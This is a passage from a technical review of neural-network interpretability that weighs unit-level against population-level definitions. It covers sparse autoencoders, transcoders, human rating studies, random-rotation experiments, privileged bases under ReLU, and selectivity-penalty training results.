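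An SAE can also handle more features than the layer has units, but its reconstruction can be wrong when several features are present at once. For the three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a layer of two units, the encoder could compute the dot product of the layer's activations with each direction. When only B is present, the dot products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the reconstruction is exact. When A and B are both present, the encoder gives each of them 0.5 instead of 1, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be.

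More elaborate algorithms might separate such cases better, but Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly because those algorithms could recover features that the network itself cannot access. Their encoder, a linear step followed by a ReLU, is about as powerful as the MLP block under study. A common variant, the Top-K SAE, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k highest activations.

A transcoder has the same two parts, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so the reconstruction error becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². Researchers can then use its features in place of the block's neurons when they trace how a model reaches an answer.

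Oikarinen and colleagues count any scalar function of the input as a unit, which includes both SAE features and the outputs of linear decoders. With units defined this broadly, any concept that a decoder can read has a matching unit, so the two definitions of interpretability no longer differ. The remaining dispute is about where a unit may come from, particularly whether one may use concept labels to build it.

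An SAE passes that test, and a classifier's accuracy does not guarantee that an SAE trained on its activations will have a zebra feature. An SAE trained near the output may still be likely to have one. If the classifier's training has gathered the pictures of each class into a tight cluster, an SAE can reconstruct the last hidden layer with few active features by learning one feature per class.

### Whether people find the new units clearer

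In the study by Bricken and colleagues, one author rated 162 features and neurons and found the features much easier to interpret. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the same question, with 481 participants recruited online, 392 of whom completed them successfully. The experiments used two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, ResNet50 and VGG16.

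On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary direction, nine contrasting images, and two more images between them. The participant picked which of the two belonged with the strongly activating set, so guessing would be right half the time. Each participant saw either neurons or dictionary directions, 40 in all.

Colin and colleagues learned the dictionary with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than an SAE. This method approximates a table of activations as the product of two tables without negative numbers, one holding directions and the other the amount of each direction in each image. They preferred it because the activations are never negative and because SAEs are sensitive to their training settings. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's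 activity on those images, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest.

| Experiment | Network | Correct, neurons | Correct, dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, with matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, with matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Experiment I shared a flaw with earlier studies. If the activating images all show fish and the contrasting ones never do, a participant can pick the fish without noticing what the neuron responds to. Experiments II and III therefore drew the contrasting images from the same or related categories. In ResNet50 this widened the gap to almost nine points, or about a third fewer errors with the dictionary. Colin and colleagues reviewed the trials and judged that the control had only partly worked.

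They also estimated how much the network's decisions depend on each direction or neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the class score. Dictionary directions and their matching neurons were about equally important in ResNet50 (p = 0.36), and the directions were slightly more important in VGG16 (p = 0.001). The participants were therefore judging clear patterns that the network uses. However, the check is only a local estimate, since nobody removed a direction and measured the effect.

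The choice of basis affected which network looked more interpretable. People found the neurons of ResNet50 and VGG16 about equally interpretable, but ResNet50 was ahead on dictionary directions, so a test of neurons alone would have underrated it. ResNet50's directions were also less concentrated on single neurons. They scored 0.40, against 0.45 for VGG16, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all neurons) to 1 (a single neuron).

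These results support the compromise, with some reservations. Neurons also did well, at 76% to 79%. The procedure picked the dominant direction out of ten, which probably favours a coherent set of images. Ten is also far fewer than the number of neurons in a layer, so the experiments show that a better basis exists for a group of similar images but do not test whether the layer has more features than units.

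Klindt and colleagues had obtained the same ranking earlier with their automatic score. Their clustered directions also scored higher than an SAE's, averaging −0.0159 against −0.0188 on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. That comparison was limited to an early layer. Colin and colleagues covered 43 layers of ResNet50 and found that accuracy with dictionary directions rose with depth (r = 0.35), while accuracy with neurons showed no clear trend (r = 0.09). Testing only an early layer may therefore have understated the benefit.

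### Concepts as sets

The human experiments used only the images that activate a unit most strongly, so they did not measure how well its whole response matches a concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define such a match more exactly in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define a concept as the set C of inputs it applies to. An SAE feature also defines a set, the inputs on which its activation is above zero. For an SAE with ReLU, these are all the points on one side of a flat boundary. A group of features defines a smaller set, the inputs on which all of them are active.

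The account distinguishes three kinds of match. A feature or group *detects* C if its set contains all of C. This is a weak condition, because a feature that is always active detects every concept. It *separates* C if its set contains all of C and no other input in the data, giving an IoU of 1. It *approximates* C if the two sets nearly coincide across the whole space of possible activations, including regions without data. Approximation matters for unfamiliar inputs, because a feature can separate dogs from everything else in a data set and still activate on other things that the data set lacks.

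Whether separation is possible depends on the concept's shape. Let D be the inputs that lack the concept, and let conv(C) be the convex hull of C, the smallest region that contains C and every straight line between its points. For a finite set of inputs:

one feature can separate C exactly when conv(C) and conv(D) do not overlap

a group of features can separate C exactly when conv(C) contains no point of D

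In the earlier layer with one unit for A and one for B, the concept "exactly one of A and B" applies to the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line between the first two points crosses the line between the last two at (0.5, 0.5), so no single feature can separate the two pairs. A group of features can, because neither (0, 0) nor (1, 1) lies on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). One feature is active when A + B is above 0.5, and another when A + B is below 1.5. Each is also active at one point where the concept does not apply, but both are active together only when exactly one of A and B is present.

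Groups also have limits, because the set a group covers is always convex. If a concept applies at positions 1 and 3 on a line but not at 2, every group that covers 1 and 3 also covers 2. For the same reason, a group can approximate a concept arbitrarily closely only if the concept is convex, apart from parts with zero probability.

These theorems concern features that could exist, and training may not produce them. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on representations of ten image classes and of restaurant and shop reviews labelled with one of five star ratings. With ReLU SAEs, a group of features did better than any single feature for 13 of these 15 concepts. For the image class "tench", a fish, using five features instead of one raised the F1-score from 0.45 to 0.77. But when Top-K SAEs were included, a single Top-K feature gave the best result for 12 of the 15 concepts. The set of inputs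 that activate a Top-K feature need not have one flat boundary, because the feature's activity also depends on which other features compete with it.

Letting a group of features, rather than a single feature, represent a concept moves the compromise back towards the population-level definition. Zhang and colleagues chose each group by ranking features against the concept's labels, so the group is a restricted kind of decoder. A single matching feature is stronger evidence that the dictionary has separated the concept than a matching group is.

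Such matches were rare in a language model. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, using 168,964 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each initial letter, they took the most specific feature that was active on 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The tokens that activated the feature were approximately the same as those beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to mean roughly "this letter near the start". As with the channels that lacked a suitable label in Network Dissection, one can say either that the SAE failed to learn the human concept or that it learned a neighbouring one.

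### Good scores from random networks

Judging features one at a time is slow, so researchers usually have a language model describe each feature, then score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether these scores depend on what a network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights.

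A large language model described 100 features sampled from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random networks. Both were far above the near-chance score of a control that gave every occurrence of a word fresh random numbers as its representation. In the smallest models, features from random networks scored lower than those from trained ones.

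Klindt and colleagues had similarly found that clusters of activity in image classifiers were more interpretable than neurons even before training. The fact that learned directions are more interpretable than neurons is therefore not by itself evidence that training produced those directions.

SAEs can find interpretable features in random networks, probably because text is already made up of sparse, meaningful parts. Suppose a word's representation is a sparse sum of features, x = Fz, where the columns of F are directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WF)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same few features active, so an SAE can still find them. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

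This raises the triviality worry again in another form, because the structure of text, rather than the labels, may guarantee a good score. Heap and colleagues argue that their result discredits the average score, not the features. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. A measure of abstractness can therefore distinguish trained from random models where the average score does not, though a wide range of tokens is only a rough sign of an abstract concept.

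Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. In one version they froze the encoder at its random starting values, and in another they froze the decoder. In a third they trained the decoder but kept each direction's cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or more (1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular). These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test that edits the model's knowledge through individual features, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The gap was larger for reconstruction, at 0.79 against 0.85.

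The directions in the third version are not fully random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its initial direction can still reach 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to the initial one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That leaves much room for learning, since two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically overlap by only about 0.02. In the other two versions, half of the SAE still trains freely. The experiment shows that heavily restricting training barely affects the scores, which is damaging, but it doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing.

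Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, Top-K recovered 99.9%. SAEs can therefore recover the known features, but whether they do depends on the type of SAE and the data, and an SAE can reconstruct the data well without recovering most of them.

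### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Another way to test a dictionary is to train it twice, changing only the random starting values. If its features belong to the network, they should reappear. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) applied this test to transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and also compared the transcoders' features with the model's own neurons. Neurons were a reasonable comparison because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

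A transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. A neuron in an MLP block similarly has input and output weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding weights of the same neuron. They count positive and negative activations of a neuron separately, because the two signs respond to different inputs and push the output in opposite directions.

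Across 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up a minority of each dictionary but about half of all feature activity in late layers. In the Gemma models, their share of late-layer activity ran from 58% in the smallest to 83% in the largest. They were much less common in early layers.

To compare training runs, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. A feature recurs if the other run contains a feature with closely matching directions. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

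| Features in dictionary | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 7,600 (94%) | 2,200 (9%) |
| 65,000 | 9,600 (94%) | 3,400 (6%) |
| 256,000 | 12,600 (89%) | 7,800 (3%) |
| 1 million | 10,500 (91%) | 11,500 (1%) |

Most of what a transcoder learns beyond the neurons thus depends on its random initialization. In one type of transcoder, the non-neuron features stayed close to where they started, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 between their initial and final encoder directions. For neuron features, the median was near zero. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder with neuron directions instead, the share of features with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder reached the same loss, so the loss does not determine which features the dictionary contains.

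The other features also had little to do with how the MLP block computes its output. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, with the MLP block's. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron features alone, and 0.05 for the other features.

The dictionary method could return any direction and was not designed to favor neurons, yet it repeatedly arrived at single neurons. This supports the unit-level definition and casts some doubt on the claim that dictionaries recover a hidden set of better units.

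### What the dictionaries add

Supporters of dictionaries can point to the last column of the table, where the recurring features that match no neuron outnumber the recurring neuron features in the largest transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they did not characterise the many features of this kind in one of the two types of transcoder they studied.

Some specific concepts also have a matching transcoder feature but no matching neuron. The researchers tested 1,500 two-word phrases. A decoder on the neurons identified the phrases almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.988, but the text that most activated the selected neuron almost never contained the phrase. The selected transcoder feature was active on the right phrase 76% of the time. The neurons therefore meet the population-level definition of interpretability but not the unit-level one, which the transcoder features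 largely meet.

In another case, Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red" using three polysemantic neurons. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons to represent "red" more cleanly. Neurons looked as coherent as transcoder features when judged only on their strongest activations, but less coherent when the examples came from the whole activation range. Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure whether the model represents the extra features. However, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, which would leave less for a dictionary to separate.

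The case for dictionaries may be stronger outside the MLP block. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among MLP neurons, where interference would be too harmful. The residual stream has no neurons, so anyone who wants separate units there has to construct them. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both trained their SAEs on the residual stream, so the weakness of the usual scores matters most where researchers have the fewest alternatives.

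## What rotating a layer does to its interpretability

Probes, principal components and dictionaries all describe a layer along directions other than its neuron axes. The two sides' most basic disagreement is over whether those axes are special, and so whether describing a layer this way loses anything.

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in a layer's space match interpretable concepts, so a unit that detects lamps is no more meaningful than most other directions. The second is that such directions are unusual, and single units match concepts because training produces a basis that gives separate factors separate units. After a random rotation of the axes, the first hypothesis predicts that the new units will match different concepts but about as many of them, while the second predicts that they will match fewer.

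### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues rotated conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205. They filled a 256 × 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and used the Gram-Schmidt procedure to make its columns perpendicular and of length 1. This gives a matrix Q that is equally likely to be any rotation of the 256-dimensional space. If f(x) is the layer's activity on image x, the rotated layer is

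r(x) = Qf(x)

Each new unit is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones. The squared weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is 1/√256, or 1/16, and even the largest is usually about 0.19. A channel that detected trains therefore contributes little to any one new unit.

The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, which contradicts the first hypothesis.

Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). A rotation in many dimensions turns a set of separate planes, each by its own angle, and Q^α turns the same planes by α times those angles. In the earlier two-unit example, the full rotation was 45 degrees, so Q^0.5 is a rotation of 22.5 degrees. The correlation between the first unit and concept A falls from 1 with no rotation to 0.92 at 22.5 degrees and 0.71 at 45 degrees. In AlexNet, the number of detectors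 also declined as α grew.

A single random matrix could give an unrepresentative result, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on Places365 (a newer set of scene photographs) and one on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, and the Places365 network, which started with more, lost more.

They also compared the best original unit for a concept with the best rotated one. The original usually matched the concept better, but the difference was not always visible in the top images. One rotated unit's top images consistently showed heads, and its poorer match was apparent only from its IoU over the whole data set. Szegedy and colleagues relied on top images, so they could have missed such differences.

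### Why the outputs stay the same

Let g be the part of the network above conv5, so that the network computes g(f(x)). For the rotated layer, define a new upper part, g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), where Qᵀ is the transpose of Q and reverses the rotation. Because QᵀQ is the identity matrix,

g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The two networks give the same output for every possible image. The same step works for any linear decoder with weights w and offset b:

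(Qw)·(Qf(x)) + b = w·f(x) + b

The new weights Qw have the same length as w, so even a decoder with a penalty on large weights does equally well after the rotation. The layer's population-level score stays the same for every concept, but its number of unique detectors drops by four fifths.

The algebra proves that suitable upper layers exist, but not that training would find them. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it would, using the Places365 network. They froze everything up to pool5, the pooling step after conv5, then reset and retrained the three layers above it, once on the original pool5 activity and once on a randomly rotated version.

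| Network | Accuracy on Places365 |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50.3% |
| Retrained, original axes | 51.9% |
| Retrained, rotated axes | 51.7% |

The small difference is roughly what one should expect, because the first retrained layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix W and can cancel the rotation by learning WQᵀ instead. If its starting weights are normally distributed and it is trained with plain gradient descent, rotating the input makes no systematic difference at any point in training, since neither the starting weights nor the updates favour particular axes. The test is therefore a useful check on the algebra, but it was very unlikely to contradict it.

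### How much the drop proves

Bau and colleagues treat interpretability as separate from discriminative power because of this drop. They are right under the unit-level definition, since one pair of layers with equal discriminative power and very different interpretability scores is enough to show that the two properties differ.

The case for the second hypothesis, that the neuron basis is the best available, is weaker. Suppose the neuron axes lie partway between a random basis and a better one in which every axis matches a concept. A random rotation would still destroy most of the detectors, so the experiment would look the same. Showing that the neuron basis is the best requires comparing it with bases chosen to be good, such as learned dictionaries and principal components. In the image classifiers where researchers made this comparison, people found both clearer than neurons.

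The 80% figure also depends on the IoU cut-off of 0.04. If rotation halved every IoU, all the units between 0.04 and 0.08 would drop out, so a large fall in the count can come from a moderate fall in the quality of the matches. The rotated layer still had about a fifth as many detectors as the original. That count provides a baseline that Network Dissection otherwise lacks, because it shows how many detectors a layer with the same information gets from arbitrary axes.

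A supporter of decoders can object that the score measures only the choice of coordinates, not what the network has learned, because rotation changes the score but not what the network does. Bau and colleagues would accept that the rotated network does the same thing, since they set out to measure something other than discriminative power. A computer program that scrambles its variables after every step and unscrambles them before the next still gives the right outputs, but it is harder to read. Rotation makes a layer harder to read in a similar way, because a researcher who could read "lamp" from one unit now has to search for its direction.

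That answer shows only that the neuron axes are convenient for people interpreting the network. To establish that the axes are a fact about the network itself, supporters of the unit-level definition need to show that its computation depends on them.

### Rotating before the nonlinearity

They argue that ReLU acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units have inputs to ReLU of (1, −1) for one image and (2, −2) for another. ReLU turns these into (1, 0) and (2, 0), which later layers can tell apart. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first, as in the earlier example, changes the inputs to (0, −1.41) and (0, −2.83). ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so no later layer can recover the difference. Rotating after ReLU would have lost no information.

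Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of axes can pass through a nonlinearity σ. They looked for every invertible matrix A that has a partner B such that

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for all x

Without a nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only matrices that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number qualify. A later step can undo the tripling of a unit's input, because ReLU simply triples the output, but no later step can undo a mixture of two units. Godfrey and colleagues also proved, conversely, that if these permitted changes map a finite set of directions onto itself, every direction in the set lies along a neuron axis. The neuron axes can therefore be recovered from ReLU alone, without any training or data, which gives "privileged basis" a precise meaning.

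Researchers tested the effect of rotation in a five-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier was about 87% accurate. They transformed one layer just before its nonlinearity, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Retraining repaired much more of the damage from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation.

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal took this further in a similar network with 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer before its ReLU, froze it and retrained everything above, then did the same to the second layer, and so on. The error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating a single layer also raised the error, especially in later layers.

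These results are compatible with the Places365 test because Zhou and colleagues rotated the activity after the layer's ReLU. The next layer can use any direction in those activations as easily as any other, but the ReLU that produces them cuts off negative values only along the neuron axes.

The experiments do not show, however, that the network needs these particular axes. If someone inserted a fixed rotation before ReLU and trained the whole network from scratch, the preceding weights could learn to cancel it. Rotating after training does damage because the weights already fit the axes on which ReLU acts.

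### Removing the ReLU

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) distinguishes privileged axes from axes that match a concept. It uses "privileged basis" for the directions that an activation function or similar operation singles out, and offers a test of whether a network's activations cluster around those directions after training, spread out evenly, or have no relation to the axes. Even activations that cluster around those directions need not correspond to anything people can name.

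Godfrey and colleagues tested more directly whether ReLU is the reason single units match concepts. If it is, rotation should not reduce the match where there is no ReLU. An ordinary ResNet-50 adds the output of each block of layers to a running sum and then applies ReLU. They trained a version without the ReLU after each addition, which still reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, and repeated the rotation experiment of Bau and colleagues on it. They also tested ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that has no activation function at that point either.

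| Network | ReLU on the block's output | Share of interpretable units after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Falls |
| Modified ResNet-50 | No | Stays about the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | Rises |

This is better evidence for the unit-level side than the original experiment, because it shows what makes the axes special. It also limits the claim to layers with a suitable nonlinearity. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer units that matched a concept, whichever basis Godfrey and colleagues used. Removing the ReLU therefore made the neurons less interpretable, to about the level of random directions.

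Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified ResNet themselves but downloaded the ordinary one, so the two may differ in more than the ReLU. The absence of a ReLU also doesn't predict the rise in ConvNeXt. If ConvNeXt's axes were arbitrary, rotating them should have made no difference, but the rise means that they matched concepts less well than random axes did. The share also rose in a convolutional layer inside the modified ResNet's blocks, which the absence of a ReLU doesn't predict either.

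### Whether different networks arrive at the same axes

Brown, Vyas and Bansal found that networks trained from different random weights do not settle on the same basis, though they might be expected to if training settles on a special one. They paired the neurons of two networks as well as possible and measured how strongly the pairs correlated. Making the networks wider hardly changed the result. At all but the smallest width, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. When both networks were given the same two frozen early blocks, the neurons of their later layers corresponded much more closely.

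*Soft Matching Distance* found that one network's axes match another's better than randomly rotated axes would. This is consistent with the poor match, because a match can be better than chance and still be poor.

Godfrey and colleagues found a similar mixture when they joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another. The combined network kept nearly all the accuracy when the connecting layer could mix channels freely. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at every layer but one. Much of the correspondence between the two networks is therefore between single units, and the rest requires combinations of units.

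Some theoretical work gives conditions under which different networks should have the same single-unit axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two sufficiently minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and adjacent layers are equivalent up to a linear transformation, then their single-unit axes must be equivalent too. Practical networks may not be minimal enough for this result to apply, because they usually have many more units than the task needs. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) studies when every optimal network has the same single-neuron tuning. Intuitively, if the neurons' tuning curves differ enough, any rotation makes the code less efficient. Neither result implies that the shared axes match human concepts.

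### Random rotations in language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, treat agreement between networks and agreement with concepts as separate questions, and use the same rotation to test both. They studied the hidden states of 12 language models from six families. For each dimension of some target, they found the one axis of the model that correlated with it most strongly on part of the data, then measured the correlation on the rest. They repeated this after rotating the model's axes by Q^α.

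| Target | Model's own axes | Random axes |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The models and the human participants read the same sentences, and the brain responses came from fMRI scans of regions that process language. The models' own axes did better than random axes in all 12 comparisons between models and, for both brain experiments, in all 12 models. They also better matched linguistic features, including grammatical correctness and ratings of how pleasant a word is. This last result bears most directly on the unit-level definition, because people can name these features.

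The advantage is consistent but small. Between models it is about 0.02, or 8% of the correlation. This is far less than the 80% loss of detectors in AlexNet, but the two percentages are not directly comparable, because an average correlation has no cut-off at which a slightly worse match counts as no match.

de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that matched each target best. The models' own axes fell well short of it, so they call these axes "partially canonical". Some shortfall was almost inevitable, because the search included the original axes among its candidates and fitted the rotation to the target. In that respect the best rotation resembles a decoder more than a rival basis that the network might have used.

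It is less obvious why the axes of a transformer's residual stream should be special, since no ReLU acts on its units one at a time. Caples and Neuhaus discuss as another sign of special axes that a few dimensions have activations on a very different scale from the rest, which mathematical accounts of the architecture don't predict. Researchers at Anthropic had ruled out several causes and hypothesised that the Adam optimiser was responsible. Adam scales the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are written, whereas plain gradient descent treats all rotations of a linear layer alike. If the hypothesis is right, training with Adam can make some axes of the residual stream special.

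Inside a language model's MLP blocks, where a nonlinearity acts on each neuron, random directions can serve as a baseline for learned features. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* examined how the features of a sparse autoencoder spread over the neurons. A single neuron accounted well for 4% of the features and two to ten neurons for another 4%, while the remaining 92% were spread over many. If the neuron axes had no special role in these features, the features' weights should be normally distributed, like those of a random direction. The replication compared the two by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. It found that the features did not weight neurons as a random direction would, so the neuron basis was still privileged.

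## Whether useful but uninterpretable features emerge in training

The rotation experiment showed that a layer can be useful even when few of its units are readable. But researchers imposed the rotation, and training might never produce such a layer by itself. Finding out whether it does requires comparing what networks learn under different training methods.

A useful feature can be uninterpretable for several reasons. A familiar concept may be mixed across many units, which makes it uninterpretable only under the unit-level definition. A network may also use a regularity that people have never named or cannot perceive. Both definitions rely on labels that people supply, so such a feature is uninterpretable under both until someone recognises it. Finally, a unit's role may make sense only to someone who knows the rest of the computation, like the 1 carried when adding 47 and 38.

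### Detectors under different training conditions

Zhou and colleagues trained several versions of AlexNet on the 205 scene categories and ran Network Dissection on each. One version had no dropout, which switches off random units during training. Another added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread.

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on detectors |
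|---|---|---|
| Three repeats with new starting weights | About 50.0% | Similar numbers |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalisation | 50.5% | Far fewer overall |

The version with batch normalisation was slightly more accurate than the others but had far fewer detectors. The three repeats had similar numbers, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the drop. Here ordinary training, without any imposed rotation, produced a layer that was just as useful but less interpretable by the unit-level definition. The count doesn't show whether the missing concepts were mixed across units or absent.

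Zhou and colleagues conjecture that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training. There are reasons to doubt this. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, so it does not treat all directions alike. ResNets and DenseNets also use it, and they had more unique detectors than AlexNet, though they had many more units in the layer examined.

Widening a layer had the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units. Accuracy on Places365 stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard network's, but many more unique detectors appeared. This fits the idea that concepts share units when units are scarce, although removing the fully connected layers may also have contributed. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Zhou and colleagues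 suggest that AlexNet may have reached the limit of how many concepts it can separate, or that scene classification may not benefit from more.

Units also tend to match concepts that help with the training task. Zhou and colleagues examined 12 self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images by solving an invented task such as reassembling a jigsaw puzzle. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its inputs contained no colour. One that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame had some detectors for people and cars.

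The main evidence that training favours interpretable units is that networks trained to classify scenes developed object detectors, although their training included no object labels and did not reward units for matching concepts. In the AlexNet trained on Places205, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the data. Some units changed concept during training. For example, two detected roads before they became detectors of cars and airplanes.

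When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on Places365, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their concept and the other 117 switched to a new one. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog detectors came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as pastures. For most of the units that switched, the new concept resembled the old one visually, usually in shape or texture.

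Useful layers also tend to contain interpretable units. Zhou and colleagues found the same link between object detectors and accuracy on three other image collections as in the action-recognition test. However, the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two clusters, and the supervised networks had both more object detectors and better features. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the difference between the two groups, so it is unclear whether the detectors themselves help.

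### Training for and against selective units

Batch normalisation changes many things at once, so it is a poor test of whether a network needs selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, controlled selectivity directly. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class has an SI of 0, and one that responds to only one class has an SI of 1. If the averages are 3 and 1, the SI is 0.5.

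They then added the average selectivity of the hidden units to the training loss:

loss = classification error − α × average SI

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

| Network and data | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.22 | 51.6% → 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.12 | No significant change |
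| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 2.5 times | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20 times | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 5 times | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10 times | Down about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward reduced it measurably, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. Ordinary training therefore produces units that are about as selective as they can be without reducing accuracy, although networks with much less selective units can be just as accurate.

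The penalty might only have rotated the networks' class information off the unit axes. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos first compared networks using a measure that ignores rotations. Networks with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the change was more than a rotation. They then searched each layer for the linear combination of units with the highest class selectivity, and this maximum also declined as the penalty grew. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it hardly changed, so directions close to the output can remain highly selective even when the units are not.

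These results cover only the trained classes, but a unit can match other concepts too. Suppose a unit detects a property that 100 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes share, with an activation of 1 when the property is present and 0 otherwise. Its μ_max is 1 and its μ_rest is 99/199, or about 0.5, so its SI is only 0.34, which is about the average for an ordinary ResNet18. A moderate drop in selectivity could therefore mean that units had moved from class-specific concepts to broader ones that people would recognise just as easily.

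That explanation fails when selectivity is close to zero, because a detector of anything more common in some classes than in others would be noticeably more selective. ResNet20 lost only about two points of accuracy with selectivity that low. This is good evidence that training can find useful units that match no class-related concept, but only when the loss favors such units.

### Interpretability and accuracy in 835 vision models

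The best evidence on networks trained without such a penalty comes from large comparisons. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. In a task much like the one Colin and colleagues used, participants picked which of two new images strongly activated a unit, and they were right about 80% of the time with natural photographs. No newer model had units that were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine, and most differences between models were not significant.

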